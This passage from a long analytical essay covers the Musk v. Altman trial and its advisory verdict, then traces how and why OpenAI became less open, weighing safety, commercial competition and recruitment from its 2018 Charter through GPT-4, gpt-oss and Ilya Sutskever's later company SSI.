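Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued on 14 May that OpenAI's certificate and the mission statement on its website had created the charitable trust, as Local News Matters reported. Relying on them was sensible because both were public and neither depended on what Musk had said in private. Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source the technology or put safety first, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

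Molo dated the breach to Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he argued that OpenAI was no longer open source after the deal and that Microsoft gained control of much of its intellectual property through licences. An internal email gave his argument some support. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that in 2022 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had asked for a new agreement under which OpenAI would pass on its AI "know-how". In his own email, Sutskever justified keeping the science from an unscrupulous rival with a great deal of hardware, but he gave no reason for selling it to one large company while withholding it from everyone else.

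Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, replied that Musk's donations had come with no restrictions and that no document supported his story. She asked why he had launched xAI as a for-profit if he really believed AGI had to come from a nonprofit, open-source lab.

The defence also had to deal with the open-source clause in the certificate. KTVU reported that OpenAI had publicly amended the document to remove the clause, and that Altman's reason was to avoid speeding up competitors. It is unclear from the log whether OpenAI changed the certificate in 2022 or Altman gave his explanation then. Either way, the amendment can't settle what Musk's money was for, because he gave most of it in 2016 and 2017, and the original certificate was still among the charity papers that OpenAI (2017) submitted in California. The removal shows that OpenAI no longer felt bound to seek open source, but also that the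 clause had meant enough to be worth removing.

### The verdict

The judge instructed jurors to decide first whether Musk had sued in time, Courthouse News reported in *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*. Only if he had would they decide whether a charitable trust existed and whether anyone had breached it, according to CP24 (2026).

The time limits for suing were two to three years, depending on the claim. Musk said he could not have sued earlier because nobody had yet broken the trust. He testified that suspecting a thief is about to steal your car "is not the same as someone stealing the car". Molo told the jury that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had been acceptable because they capped its returns, while the 2023 deal was far larger and gave it wider rights. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, replied that the claim against Microsoft was too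 late if Musk knew or should have known of it before 14 November 2021. In September 2020, Musk had posted on Twitter that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Michigan Public (2026) noted that the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The jury also did not have to decide what "Yup" meant or how broadly "when applicable" applied. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to Musk, its other donors or the public to open-source its technology.

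Other people could still raise the question. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the nonprofit's beneficiaries are the public, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have the power to protect its charitable purpose on the public's behalf. A private understanding between Musk and Sutskever would be a weak defence against such a claim, because the public never agreed to it. But in April 2025, the California attorney general declined to join Musk's suit.

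## Did OpenAI become less open for the reason the email gave?

Safety, the reason the email gave, only partly explains why OpenAI became less open. OpenAI cited safety when it held back a language model in 2019. The larger change came in 2023, when it stopped explaining how it built its best models. Sutskever said then that the main reason was competition, and that he expected safety to become the main reason later. Some signs of that shift have appeared since, though they mostly concern who gets access to a model and when.

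### Three explanations

The email gives two possible motives for a lab to start open and become less open later: safety and recruitment. Unsurprisingly, it doesn't mention commercial competition, since OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell in January 2016. Each motive would produce a different pattern.

| Motive | What the lab would withhold | What it would still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Dangerous models and the methods for building them | Harmless models and safety research, even if rivals gain from them |
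| Competition | Anything that helps rivals, dangerous or not | Whatever costs it little or hurts a rival |
| Recruitment | More and more, once pay or prestige attracts researchers anyway | Work that builds its researchers' reputations |

Recruitment can be a strong motive for openness. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this builds their reputation with peers and future employers. He thought this probably mattered most to the most capable young researchers, who gain most from showing their abilities. A lab that wants to hire them has a reason to be open that is "quite independent of any altruistic concern". Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all regularly presented their latest work at the time, so OpenAI's early papers are weak evidence of its founders' generosity.

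Safety and competition are hard to tell apart as motives, because the careless rival with overwhelming hardware in Sutskever's email could also be OpenAI's biggest commercial competitor. Keeping a design from Google would serve both. The most informative cases are therefore models that are valuable but not yet very dangerous. A lab would be willing to explain how it built them if it cared mainly about safety, but not if it cared mainly about competition.

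### What the recruitment remark shows

Within days of the email's release in March 2024, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz singled out its parenthesis about recruitment. In TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, he concluded that the lab's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". He has a good case, because recruitment was the only reason for sharing that Sutskever gave, even though Hassabis had just asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever was also writing privately to colleagues he had no need to impress.

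But Kantrowitz also paraphrased Sutskever as calling openness a recruiting "ploy", which goes too far. A ploy involves deception, and OpenAI did publish most of its research for several years, so someone who joined in 2016 to publish papers could do so. The founders did keep from recruits that Sutskever expected the publishing to end, which might have mattered a great deal to anyone who had turned down a better-paid job. Sutskever also may not have listed every reason for openness in a parenthesis in a quick note. Three weeks earlier, Altman had given Levy a different reason, that openness would prevent a single dominant AI.

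Other readers took the email as a sign of early caution. VentureBeat presented it as a clarification that "open" did not necessarily mean open source, much as OpenAI's own post had. The best support for this reading is the email's date. Sutskever wrote it before OpenAI had a product, shareholders or Microsoft's money, so he cannot have invented the safety argument to protect profits.

Even if Sutskever was sincere in 2016, OpenAI could have acted for another reason later. Kantrowitz wrote that OpenAI had stopped releasing its biggest models either because it believed it was close to AGI or because it was using that closeness as cover. He also noted that because Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, OpenAI had to be close enough to AGI to justify secrecy but far enough away to keep earning money for Microsoft. What OpenAI released, and the reasons it gave at the time, are a better guide to its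 motives than the email alone.

### From the Charter to GPT-3

OpenAI first told the public to expect less openness in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter gave no commercial reason for secrecy. It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter made the email's plan public and improved on it by separating safety research from the rest of the science, which Sutskever had not done.

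Ten months later, in February 2019, OpenAI acted on this with GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper about the model but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It said it was worried about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. Over the following months it released larger versions and watched for misuse, and in November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

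Competition does not explain this well, since a company protecting a commercial secret would be unlikely to give it away nine months later. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, but getting attention didn't require eventually releasing the full model.

Still, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 differed from the policy Sutskever had described. He had worried that someone with enormous hardware would build an AI that improved very rapidly, while OpenAI in 2019 worried about ordinary people producing deceptive text. OpenAI also published the science and withheld the weights, whereas the email had proposed keeping the science private. Withholding the weights soon proved to be limited protection, because the paper contained most of the information needed to rebuild the model. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University built and released their own version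 of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI's reasons became more mixed as it started to need revenue. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3, including the model's size and the sources of its training data, but offered the model itself only through a paid service. It gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would fund its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and a service would let OpenAI cut off people who misused it. Only the last reason is about safety. The service also let outsiders use the technology without owning it, which fits Sutskever's definition of "open" quite well.

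### Open models as a weapon against rivals

By 2022, OpenAI's leaders were also considering openness as a way to compete. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone could download. On 1 October, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Altman thought this would deter others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email disclosed in the Musk case, quoted in Willison, 2026).

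OpenAI would lose little commercially by giving away a model well behind its best, and investors would have little reason to fund a newcomer's model if an equally good one were free.

Sutskever wanted to go further. In texts from that year, which Heath reproduces in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, he told colleagues he worried that OpenAI treated open source as a side show and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wanted to put the technology in the hands of as many developers as possible. She listed maintaining OpenAI's lead and reducing competition among the long-term benefits, but said that rushing out a model because Stability AI was about to release one was "not in line at all with my motivations".

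These messages are consistent with the 2016 email, which allowed OpenAI to share while AI was still weak. But Sutskever had justified early sharing as a way to attract researchers, and he now wanted to use it to damage a competitor. Someone who accepts the racing argument could defend this on safety grounds, since fewer well-funded rivals would make the race less crowded, but neither Altman nor Sutskever did so in these messages. OpenAI did not release the model, so the exchange is better evidence of how its leaders thought about openness than of what they did.

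### GPT-4 and the "competitive phase"

OpenAI stopped sharing the science of its best models when it announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The accompanying 98-page paper reported test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons, but didn't say which mattered more.

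The next day, Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research: ‘We were wrong’*). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He gave Fortune the same answer, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …*).

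He was clearest at Stanford, in a talk the university published on 26 April. The interviewer asked whether safety had driven the decision to close the models, or whether the company had needed money from Microsoft and others. In the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), Sutskever replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to drive the decision. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said. He expected that safety would one day be the obvious and immediate reason not to open-source.

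This is the best evidence available on OpenAI's motives, because Sutskever had every reason to give the more flattering answer. It also settles Kantrowitz's question for GPT-4. OpenAI kept the explanation of a valuable model private, and Sutskever, its chief scientist, openly said the model wasn't dangerous enough to justify the secrecy, so he wasn't using closeness to AGI as cover.

At Stanford he also gave a rough threshold for when an AI is too powerful to release, which he had not done in the email. He said open-sourcing was "a great thing" for less capable models because it prevents power from concentrating in the hands of whoever builds them. His example of an AI too powerful to release was one that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space, hiring the technicians and combining the results of the experiments. He admitted that people could debate exactly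 where the line should be.

One of his answers to Vincent is harder to reconcile with the email. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He added that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extraordinarily powerful. But he had already told his co-founders this in 2016, when he also said that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being. He may have meant that OpenAI's public promises were wrong, or he may have come to think that even the early sharing was a mistake. The email was still private, so Vincent could not ask him why he described a plan he had held for seven years as a change of mind.

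OpenAI may have had other reasons for the secrecy. Vincent asked whether it was hiding its training data because of possible copyright claims. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

Competition and safety can also work together. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, told Kahn that the company had spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making it safer and easier to use. Under the racing argument, protecting a lead gives a company time for such work. But Sutskever did not justify the secrecy this way. OpenAI also spent much of that time improving the product, as a purely commercial company would have.

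Critics thought the secrecy made GPT-4 less safe. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that there was "merit" in the idea that having more people study a model would help develop safeguards, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, dismissed the safety argument and thought the decision made "business sense". Downes was largely right about GPT-4, and Sutskever had more or less said so himself.

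Recruitment had become a weaker reason to publish by then. Sutskever told the Stanford audience that universities could no longer afford to compete at the leading edge of AI, so researchers who wanted to work on the largest models had few places to go. A rival still thought openness might attract them. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name …* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who preferred to work on open-source projects.

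### After GPT-4

OpenAI continued to give competition as a reason for being less open. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. The company said it had considered user experience, "competitive advantage" and its own ability to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The commercial reason was real, because a rival could have used the full reasoning to train its own model, a practice called distillation.

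In August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI classed as high risk. This is close to what we would expect if safety were the reason OpenAI became less open, because it tested the models for danger and released them after they passed.

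The timing points to competition as well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could reason roughly as well as o1. Less than two weeks later, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. That spring, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company* asked whether closing up had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for business. OpenAI kept the training data for gpt-oss private, and two days after releasing the model it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not publish. Either motive would lead a company to publish the weaker model's weights and keep the stronger model's private.

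OpenAI has been more open about risks than about methods. The GPT-4 paper included a "system card", a long account of the model's dangers and what OpenAI had done to reduce them, and OpenAI has published similar documents with later models. The GPT-5 system card described tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but did not say how many parameters the model had. The Charter had promised roughly this division, and Bostrom had recommended something like it. But OpenAI chooses most of the tests and decides what to report, so outsiders learn less from a system card than they would from testing the model freely.

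*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what it could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July 2026. Security was clearly the reason for the delay, which was the closest OpenAI had come since GPT-2 to the restraint Sutskever predicted. But it was a temporary restriction on access, and it came from the government. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, had told Vincent in 2023 that individual companies should not make such decisions alone.

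### Sutskever after OpenAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI has been far more secretive than OpenAI. It published no research in its first two years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), and for most of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a recruitment page. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product or revenue. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

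In 2016 Sutskever thought a new lab needed to share its work to hire people. SSI didn't share its work when it was new, presumably because his reputation and several billion dollars were enough to attract researchers.

Sutskever's reasons for secrecy are less clear at SSI than they were at OpenAI. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how machines might learn as efficiently as people do. He said he had a lot of opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He attributed this to "circumstances" and did not mention danger. He also said that AI now had more companies than ideas, which would make an unpublished idea valuable. Competition is therefore the more likely explanation, although a method that made AI learn much faster could also be dangerous to publish.

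He had changed his mind about another kind of openness, releasing AI gradually. SSI's original plan was to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without releasing weaker products along the way. He told Patel that "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He argued that even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine much more powerful systems, and that reading an essay about one is no substitute for seeing it: "You’ve got to be showing the thing." Once people could see how powerful AI was, he expected governments and the public to want to act, and AI companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety. In 2023 he had said that safety would eventually replace competition as the reason for closing models. More than two years later, he thought the big change in how companies approached safety was still to come.

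Sutskever's new advice to let people see and use powerful AI mostly leaves his 2016 view intact, because he did not propose publishing the methods or the weights. A company could follow it and still keep all of its science private. But in the email, everyone would enjoy the fruits of AI "after its built", and he now wanted the public to see and use it in stages. He also described deployment as a period of trial and error in which an AI would learn on the job, which would give people more time to react than the hard takeoff in the email.

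The email's own reasoning counts against showing a powerful AI early, because rivals learn what is possible. Bostrom had listed openness about capabilities among the kinds of openness that might make a race closer. Sutskever did not commit SSI to showing its AI early. He said only that his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company", which at that point had not shown the public anything.
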